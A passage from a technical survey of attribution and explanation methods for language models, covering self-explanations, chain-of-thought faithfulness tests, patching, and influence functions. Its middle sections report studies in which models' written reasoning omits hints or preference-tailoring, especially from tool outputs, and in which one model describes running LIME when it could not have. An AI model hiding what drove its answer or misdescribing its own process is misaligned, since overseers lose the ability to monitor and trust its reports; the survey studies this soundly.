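They compared the results with three post-hoc methods, which explain an answer by changing the records and querying the model again:

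- LEMON is a relative of LIME designed for matching records.
- CERTA copies values from other records until the answer flips. A field's score is the share of flips in which that field had changed.
- MINUN looks for the shortest series of word edits that flips the answer.

Their hybrid method, Ellmer, first collects self-explanations from all three prompts and keeps the features that most often rank near the top. It then runs one of the post-hoc methods on those features only. At the word level, it starts with five words and adds more if their total score is too low. Five words have 32 possible subsets, while the 37 words in an average car-parts record have about 137 billion, so narrowing the search can avoid a great many calls.

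A deletion test measured faithfulness by removing the top 10 to 90 percent of features and computing the model's F1 score. A lower score indicates greater faithfulness.

| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods | Ellmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens consumed | fewest | most | in between |
| Faithfulness, fields | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
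| Field counterfactuals that flip the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% | 82–100% |

Ellmer's explanations were almost as faithful as those of the post-hoc methods. The version built on CERTA differed from CERTA by an average of 0.01 in faithfulness, although across all conditions the post-hoc methods were slightly more faithful, by a statistically significant margin. The paper's abstract reports that Ellmer uses up to one order of magnitude fewer tokens, while its results section reports one to two orders of magnitude. As with AttriBoT's pruning, words discarded in the first stage get no score.

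The tests favor methods that work by changing the input. CERTA's counterfactuals flipped the answer every time because CERTA finds them by editing records until the answer flips. But the self-explanations were also unstable. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between scores from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means full agreement.

Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had computed their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME and gave formulas, but it couldn't have run LIME within one response. In some cases it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME, while Llama's descriptions changed from one record to the next. Models may be bad at putting numbers on their reasons, so these results are weaker evidence about explanations in ordinary sentences.

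### What written reasoning leaves out

Young tested whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. He gave the 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint toward a wrong option, for 41,832 runs in total. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

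| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint. Evidently, much of the reasoning mentions the professor without stating that the hint determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study but 39 percent in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that introduced the six hints. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser judge and possible updates to the model.

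By a keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so people who see only the answer learn much less. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint, but the prompt asked them to select an option, not to justify it, so a short answer that omits the hint is weak evidence of suppression.

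*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models in conditions closer to how software agents work. The models received information about a user's preferences, such as political views, before a question on which they otherwise took no firm side. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or as a tool's output. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 percent of the answers followed the preference. For these answers, the researchers counted how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer to the user.

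In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than from a user message, and also when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete for user messages. Reasoning is least complete for inputs like web pages, where someone might use it to find the line that made an agent misbehave.

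Larger models are not reliably better at this. In Young's test, size explained only 7 percent of the variation between models, and Gema and colleagues found the same gaps in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Training seems to matter more. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason, mentioned a professor's hint 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 43.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model without that training. Newer models did better in the two families where Young tested successive generations. DeepSeek rose from 74.8 to 89.9 percent and Qwen from 56.3 to 68.3 percent.

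### Why incomplete explanations can still be useful

Defenders of written reasoning object to the standard these tests apply. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also argues that mentioning one is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model may mention it only when checking an answer it has already reached.

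The evaluation organization METR makes a more practical argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave three models math problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues required a calculation, such as adding 4,002 to the length of a phrase. Of the 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, only three plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected clue use 99.3 percent of the time and correctly identified 96.2 percent of the runs without clues. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial and the reasoning never acknowledged it.

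METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it is easy to notice when a model correctly answers a very hard problem without a derivation. Influence is harder to detect when it leaves no such trace. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preference, and it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 0.02 when the preference was in a user message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence about calculations a model can't do without it, but poor evidence about a preference or suggestion that can sway the answer without any working.

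Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. A model diagnoses a patient, for instance, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

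(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 such pairs from health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information an outside reader could not have guessed.

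But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and wrote that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that explanation.

Scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a stronger effect of size when a model has to edit an input so that its own answer changes, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success.

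### Selecting the smallest sufficient subset

A rationale can also consist of words from the input. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best rationale for an output token y as the smallest set S of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict y:

minimize |S| such that y is the most probable next token given S.

Their example is a news sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". Unlike a list of scores, such a rationale comes with a guarantee that the selected words are enough for the prediction.

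Each token can be in or out of the rationale, so 20 tokens have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets, and each additional token doubles that number. A search can start with the smallest subsets and stop at the first one that works, but the number to check still grows quickly. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Greedy rationalization builds one subset, one token at a time. It tries each token alone and keeps the one that makes y most probable. It then tries adding each remaining token to those already kept, again keeps the best one, and repeats this until y is the top prediction. With 20 tokens, the first round takes 20 model calls and the second takes 19, so a four-token rationale takes 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 = 74 calls, all on very short inputs.

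| Tokens in the rationale | Greedy calls | Exact search, smallest subsets first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | up to 210 |
| 4 | 74 | up to 6,195 |
| 8 | 132 | up to 263,949 |

The greedy choice can miss words that matter only together. Suppose a prompt contains "fashion", "capital" and "France", and the model answers "Paris". Of the three words, "fashion" alone gives "Paris" the highest probability, so the algorithm picks it first. If "capital" and "France" are enough together but neither is enough with "fashion", the algorithm ends up with all three words instead of two, because it never removes a word. Trying to drop each selected word at the end would take three more calls and fix this case, though not every case.

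Vafa and colleagues ran the exact search on 40 examples and found that greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times the minimum length. Rationales built by adding tokens in order of integrated-gradients score were 5.2 times the minimum. Still, more than half of the greedy rationales included at least one word from a sentence that the researchers had inserted as a distraction.

Models also behave oddly when given only a few isolated words. When GPT-2's only input was the word "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction was another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the model on text with randomly missing words, which didn't hurt its predictions on full text. But the rationale then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original, and users of a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it this way.

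Each output token needs its own rationale, which is slow for long answers. Selecting whole sources for a whole answer would be much faster. In the 70-billion-parameter example, finding two sufficient sources among 50 takes 50 passes over one source each and 49 passes over two, or 2.1×10¹⁵ operations, about 6 percent as many as leave-one-out. If two sentences in the prompt state the library fee, this search returns one of them, whereas leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The search doesn't show that the other sentence exists, or which one the model used when both were present.

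## Attributing outputs to model components and training examples

When a prompt states the library fee twice, a researcher can look inside the model to find out which statement it used. For example, one attention head may have copied "ten cents" from the second sentence into the answer. The possible causes are now heads and neurons instead of sentences, and there are many more of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. A researcher can also ask where the model learned that libraries charge for late books. The possible sources are its training documents, which can number in the billions.

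### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching scores model components roughly the way leave-one-out scores sentences. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a late fee for books of ten cents a day in one and fifty in the other. The program runs the model on the fifty-cent prompt and saves its activations. It then runs the model on the ten-cent prompt, replacing the output of one attention head with the saved value. Suppose the logit of "Ten" is normally 4 above the logit of "Fifty", but only 1 above it after the replacement. The head's score is the drop of 3, which indicates that it carried much of the information about the fee.

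Patching requires a separate forward pass for each component. The 70-billion-parameter example has 5,120 heads, so patching every head over 5,000 tokens takes 3.6×10¹⁸ operations, or more than three hours at an A100's nominal peak. Patching its 2.3 million neurons would take about two months. Rerunning only the layers above each patch would halve these times on average.

Like leave-one-out, activation patching misses redundancy. If two heads both copy the fee, replacing the activations of only one changes the output little. Searching for groups of heads, as SPEX does for groups of sentences, would take many more runs.

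### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every replacement at once:

score = (a − a′) · ∂ℓ/∂a.

Here a is the component's activation on the ten-cent prompt, a′ is its activation on the fifty-cent prompt, and ℓ is the difference between the two logits. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for any number of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this method is input-times-gradient applied inside the model.

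It therefore shares the weakness that the slope at one point can be a poor guide to a large change. This is common in attention. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the fee sentence and 0.01 on another, because their raw scores differ by 4.6. If the replacement makes the raw scores equal, the weight on the fee sentence falls by 0.49, to 0.5. The slope of the softmax at 0.99 is only 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.046, which is too small by a factor of ten. The error grows as the head puts more of its weight in one place.

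### Dual Path Attribution

*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, ICML 2026) also uses one forward and one backward pass, but it doesn't need a second prompt. The group posted the same method under the title *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

The method starts from the target token's unembedding vector, the direction in the last hidden state that raises this token's logit. It passes this vector back through the layers, holding the activations from the forward pass fixed. At each layer, the vector includes the indirect effects through the layers above. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector at that point, so each additional component requires one more dot product but no further runs of the model.

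The two paths in the name are content and control. A feed-forward neuron in a Llama model multiplies a content value by a gate value, and adjustable weights divide credit for the product between the two. In attention, the values are the content, and the queries and keys are the control.

All of the paper's main experiments weight the two factors equally. With that setting, the rules appear to be the same as AttnLRP's, including those for softmax and normalization. The paper's comparisons omit AttnLRP, the closest method, so they show an advantage only over less similar methods.

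Jantsch and colleagues' method is faster than activation patching. With Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371. On short factual prompts, it took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15. Its peak memory on SQuAD was slightly higher, at 17.5 GB against 15.6 GB.

The scores also agree fairly well with exact patching for heads that have a real effect. The researchers scored all 1,024 heads both ways on 200 sentences in which the model has to choose the correct one of two names. The two top-20 lists shared 70 percent of their heads, and the rank correlation among heads with a real effect was 0.905. Over all heads it was only 0.39, because about 900 of them did almost nothing and their order is mostly noise.

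The researchers also ran deletion and insertion tests on the components. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

| Method | Factual prompts | Choosing between two names |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads ranked by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

In the paper's table, a simple ranking of heads by activation size did better than the method on the names task, although the text claims the method did best on both tasks. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the method's weaker result partly to explaining only the correct token's logit. A head can also help by lowering the wrong name's logit, but the method doesn't count that contribution.

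### Learning which components to keep

Arora and colleagues use more compute to get a better ranking. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, starts every component's score at zero and adjusts the scores by training. At each step, the program picks a random number k and turns the scores into masks between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a mask of 0.7 outputs 70 percent of its own activation and 30 percent of its activation from the second prompt. A backward pass then computes how each score should change to favor the original answer.

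The masks come from a sigmoid function, with a constant added to all scores so that the masks sum to the budget. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, while a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, so a component that belongs to a small set also belongs to every larger one. Older mask-learning methods have to train again for each sparsity level.

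The paper proves that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are integrated gradients, reweighted and shifted to average zero. Further steps account for the effect of other components having already been replaced, which a single backward pass through the intact model cannot do.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on 12 model-task pairs from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which cover four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The components here are attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the input. The test keeps the highest-scored components, replaces the rest with activations from the second prompt, and divides the remaining logit difference by that of the full model. The circuit score averages this ratio over sets from 0.1 to 100 percent of the components. Compactness measures how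 often the right answer still has the higher logit, and gives more weight to small sets.

| Method | Passes per task | Circuit score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Input-times-gradient | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 backward | 1.29 | 0.46 |
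| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 backward | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Input-times-gradient did little better than a random order, which scores about 0.25. Its ranking differed from those of the better methods mainly on the feed-forward blocks rather than the attention heads. A separate implementation of attribution patching scored higher, at 0.77 to 0.95 on the ten combinations it covered, but still well below integrated gradients.

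Expected gradients offer the best trade-off between accuracy and compute among the gradient methods. For each example, they take the gradient at one random point on the path between the two prompts, instead of at 10 or 30 points. The errors average out over the examples, so expected gradients match integrated gradients with a small fraction of the passes.

Activation patching used by far the most passes but ranked below several approximations. It measures the exact effect of replacing one component while the others stay intact, whereas the test replaces many at once, so patching's measurements are not the best guide to the test results.

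Matryoshka attribution's lead depends on the measure. Components that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every set size would have a circuit score of about 1, so the method's score of 2.06 means that the components it kept favored the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model. The training maximizes this same logit difference, which rewards leaving out components that reduce it. On compactness, which doesn't reward exceeding the full model's logit difference, the method is barely ahead of integrated gradients.

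The gap in circuit score is even larger for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The method scores 6.59 using 5,000 backward passes, while integrated gradients with 10 steps scores 1.61. This is strong evidence that the method finds the connections that push toward the answer, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful circuit would favor the answer about as strongly as the model does, not 6.6 times as strongly.

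The learned scores also describe a whole task, because training needs hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs and yields one ranking for all of them. The method is therefore better suited to a researcher studying how a model does arithmetic than to a user asking about one answer.

### Tracing connections in batches

A backward pass with AttnLRP assigns relevance to the hidden state of every token at every layer, but it doesn't show which earlier states that relevance came from. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover the connections between states to build attribution graphs, which they use to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one, such as "dollars" to "cents" in the library answer.

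For each token in the upper of two layers, the program multiplies the gradient saved in the first backward pass by the token's hidden state to get a single number, then backpropagates from that number to the lower layer. The result shows how much each hidden state in the lower layer contributed. For n tokens, this takes n backward passes per pair of layers.

Batching reduces the number of backward passes from n, the number of tokens, to n/B, rounded up. The program makes B copies of the lower layer's states and starts each copy's backward pass from a different upper token. One pass then fills B rows of the table of connections. With 1,508 tokens and B = 8, this takes 189 passes instead of 1,508.

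The amount of arithmetic stays the same because each pass now processes eight copies. The time falls only while the GPU has idle capacity, as the timings in seconds for Qwen3-0.6B on an A100 show.

| Tokens | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

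At 1,508 tokens, a batch of 16 is slower than a batch of 8 and uses about twice the memory (1,290 MB instead of 649 MB). So batching helps most with short prompts, which were already quick to explain. On the agent benchmark in the same study, prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so a batch of 8 would still require 1,547 passes per pair of layers.

The graph often isn't needed. On three of the four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues could explain most failures from the scores on the input tokens alone, which take one backward pass to compute. On math problems, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. They suspect that explaining these failures requires tracing individual neurons, which would take far more compute.

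### Influence functions

The exact way to measure what a training document contributed is to remove it and train the model again. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

influence of example i = ∇f · (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here f is the quantity to explain, such as the loss on the answer "Ten cents a day", and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not its input. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the training loss curves in every direction, and the small number λ keeps the inverse stable. If f is a loss, a positive influence means removing the example would make the answer less likely.

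The curvature matters because a training example moves the weights furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The gradient is (1, 1) for the answer, (2, 0) for training example A and (0, 1) for training example B. A plain dot product with the answer's gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing each term by the curvature along that weight changes the scores to 0.2 for A and 10 for B, so B now ranks above A.

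For a model with billions of weights, the per-example training gradients and the full Hessian are too large to store. A gradient has one number per weight, so each one takes 16 GB in half precision for an 8-billion-parameter model. Gradients for a million training examples would take 16 petabytes, and the Hessian, with 6.4×10¹⁹ entries, would take 128 exabytes. Recomputing the gradients instead of storing them requires a backward pass over the entire training set for every new batch of questions.

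### Approximating the curvature

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues made influence functions usable on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and approximates the full table of each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the full table would have 4.5×10¹⁵ entries, while the two small ones have 134 million together. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each direction these tables define.

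EK-FAC solves the problem of the Hessian but not that of the training gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because it recomputed the gradients.

### Shrinking the gradients

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the original gradients, so TRAK can store the short lists and reuse them for every query. But the random matrix is itself enormous. Reducing the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 1,024 numbers takes a matrix with 17 billion entries.

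A layer's gradient is a table with a row per output and a column per input. LoGra (Choe et al., 2024) shrinks the rows and columns separately, from 4,096 by 4,096 to 32 by 32, using two matrices of 131,072 entries each. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) avoids these matrices by keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries, as dropout does.

LoRIF compresses LoGra's small tables further. It approximates each one as the product of one column and one row, so a table of 32 by 32 takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues use much of the saved space to make the tables larger. A table of 64 by 64 has four times as many entries but takes twice the storage when compressed this way. Using the larger table gives better scores than using the same storage for a more exact copy of the smaller one.

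Larger tables would normally make the curvature too big again, since its size grows with the square of the number of entries, so LoRIF keeps only the main directions in which the training gradients vary. In one test where LoGra and LoRIF used tables of the same size, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96 percent of which went to loading gradients from disk. The row-and-column format cut the total to 11 seconds, and the simplified curvature cut it to 7.

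The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, so 1 is perfect. The table gives results for GPT-2 small with about 233,000 training examples.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
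|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |

LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage to reach the same agreement at the two smaller sizes, but its advantage is modest at the largest. Even EK-FAC only loosely predicts the effects of retraining. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed single examples from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 with 50 random seeds. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGra's.

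Storing full gradients for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take about 530 petabytes. LoRIF indexed these examples in 334 GiB, less than 100 KB per example, and scored them all against 1,000 queries in under four minutes. LoGra took 1,815 GiB and 18 minutes.

Retraining a model of this size many times is impractical, so the researchers trained it for one more step on the highest-scored examples and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. It rose by 0.26 percent with LoRIF and 0.18 percent with LoGra. With a larger LoRIF index of 1,335 GiB, it rose by 0.39 percent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) has since used LoRIF's format to trace a model's loss of safety back to its training data.

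### Storing one bit per number

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes EOGP, a method for compressing training gradients. EOGP first uses EK-FAC to rescale the gradients by the curvature and discard most directions. Among the remaining directions, it keeps the combinations that capture the most variation in the training gradients. It stores only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus one average size per layer component.

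Suppose the coordinates are 0.9, −1.1, 1.0 and −0.6. The program stores the signs +, −, +, − and the average size, 0.9. For a query with coordinates 2, −1, 1 and 0, the exact dot product is 3.9 and the estimate is 0.9 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 3.6. Each coordinate takes a sixteenth of its usual space, and the program uses the saved space to keep more coordinates.

For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB, a factor of 540,000. On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra, LoRIF and another method did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to an uncompressed influence function that needs 162 MB and uses K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC.

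For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues could only measure how closely each method agreed with EK-FAC's rankings. EOGP agreed more closely than its rivals at equal storage. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC on the top examples also predicted the results of retraining better, with a correlation of 0.95. This makes agreement with EK-FAC a reasonable substitute for retraining tests, but nobody has checked that the relationship holds for a model 250 times as large.

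EOGP also has a fixed overhead. Each layer component needs a shared matrix of about 1 GB, and the storage formula implies 448 components in the 32-billion-parameter model, for a total of nearly 450 GB. The signs take up more space than the matrices only with more than about 4 million examples.

Even with compression, every training gradient must be computed once. On an Nvidia B200, a newer data-center chip than the A100, this takes EOGP 0.247 seconds per example for the 32-billion-parameter model and LoGra 0.278 seconds. A million fine-tuning examples would take one chip about three days. At the same rate, a billion pretraining documents would take nearly eight years of chip time and 116 TB of storage. Neither Li and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues have tested their methods on a large model's full pretraining data.

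## How much faithfulness the savings cost

An attribution method that saves compute or memory can mislead by failing to match the full method it replaces, or by matching it closely and reproducing its mistakes. Even a method that reproduced leave-one-out scores exactly would miss a fee that the prompt states twice, because removing either mention leaves the other in place.

### The price of approximation within one method

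The loss is easiest to measure when the full and approximate versions belong to the same method. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, made this comparison on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. HETA gives token i the score

Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ).

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention that flows to the target word, and Iᵢ measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change when the program masks the token. Sᵢ is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. It should detect tokens whose gradient is close to zero even though a large change to them would matter, but it is only a partial remedy. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the curvature at x = 1 has a magnitude of only 0.17, far less than the 0.993 by which x raises f.

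Computing exact curvature is also infeasible, because a prompt of 1,024 tokens with embeddings of 5,120 numbers has about 27 trillion second derivatives. HETA estimates the curvature it needs by multiplying the table of these derivatives by random vectors, which doesn't require building the table. The low-rank version keeps only the 64 main directions of curvature. Other versions compute curvature in only four layers, or split the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.

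The paper scores each version by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the area above the deletion curve. RISE uses the area below it, so on a curve that runs from 1 to 0, AOPC is 1 minus the RISE score. A higher AOPC is better.

The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3.

| Version of HETA | Time for 1,000 examples | Peak memory | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 520 s | 47.0 GB | 0.60 |
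| Low-rank | 375 s | 39.0 GB | 0.58 |
| Four layers | 345 s | 37.2 GB | 0.56 |
| Windows | 325 s | 33.1 GB | 0.55 |
| Low-rank and windows | 275 s | 30.2 GB | 0.57 |

The low-rank version takes 28 percent less time and uses 17 percent less memory, and its AOPC falls by 0.02. The drop is probably real, because AOPC fell by 0.01 or 0.02 on all four models. A drop of this size on one model alone could be noise, since results varied between runs by up to 0.05.

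The loss of 0.02 is also larger than it looks, because AOPC scores differ little between good and bad methods. In another of the paper's tests, on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, the runner-up, GiLOT, scored 0.59, and integrated gradients came last with 0.52. A loss of 0.02 is a quarter of that range and twice HETA's lead over GiLOT. Replacing curvature entirely with squared gradients lowered HETA's AOPC on GPT-J from 0.61 to 0.52.

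In the last row of the table, adding the low-rank approximation to the windowed version made it faster and, unexpectedly, also raised its AOPC on all four models. The version that needs the least compute is therefore not the least faithful. Perhaps keeping only the main directions filters some noise out of the curvature estimates.

HETA's absolute figures are hard to believe. At an A100's nominal peak speed, 520 seconds is enough for five or six forward passes per example, but the masking term alone needs one per token, or 1,024. The 70-billion-parameter Llama supposedly ran in 49.7 GB on a single card, about a third of what its weights take at 16 bits. The paper also reports values of up to 5.10 for a score that it defines as having a maximum of 1. HETA is therefore weak evidence about the size of the loss, but the direction of the loss fits better-documented cases, such as AttriBoT, whose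 agreement with leave-one-out fell as its proxy model got smaller, and FlashTrace, which did about 10 percent worse than its exhaustive version.

### When the costly method is the doubtful one

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* measures how well backward methods reproduce leave-one-out scores, and incidentally tests leave-one-out itself. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify single sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). They computed exact leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time, then correlated every other method's scores with them. They also measured the area between two deletion curves, much as Achtibat and colleagues did for AttnLRP. Higher is better in every column.

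| Method | SST, agreement with leave-one-out | SST, deletion | IMDB, agreement with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

AttnLRP is a poor substitute for leave-one-out by the first measure, but it is better by the second and uses a fraction of the compute. The gap is small on single sentences. On whole reviews, both LRP variants score about twice as high as leave-one-out.

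Redundancy probably explains why leave-one-out falls behind, as it does AtMan's failure on film reviews. Deleting one compliment from a review hardly changes the model's prediction, but the deletion test then removes the others too, which does change it. Long reviews contain more repetition than single sentences, which would explain why leave-one-out falls so much further behind on IMDB.

The paper traces AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to two of its rules. One is the rule that splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others 6. The function is the same, but the explanation depends on where the programmer put the brackets. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both cases, since setting any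 of them to zero makes the product zero. (Shapley values would give each factor 8.)

To test this on data, the researchers built two small image classifiers that compute the same function but multiply their attention matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79, and neither set had any real correlation with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as theory requires, but those scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so consistency between equivalent networks evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's sensitivity to multiplication order matters less in ordinary transformers, where the softmax between the two products fixes their order.

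The softmax rule may also reduce agreement with leave-one-out. It relies on the slope at the current raw scores, which gives little information about the effect of removing a token entirely. That would explain why CP-LRP, which omits the rule, agrees better.

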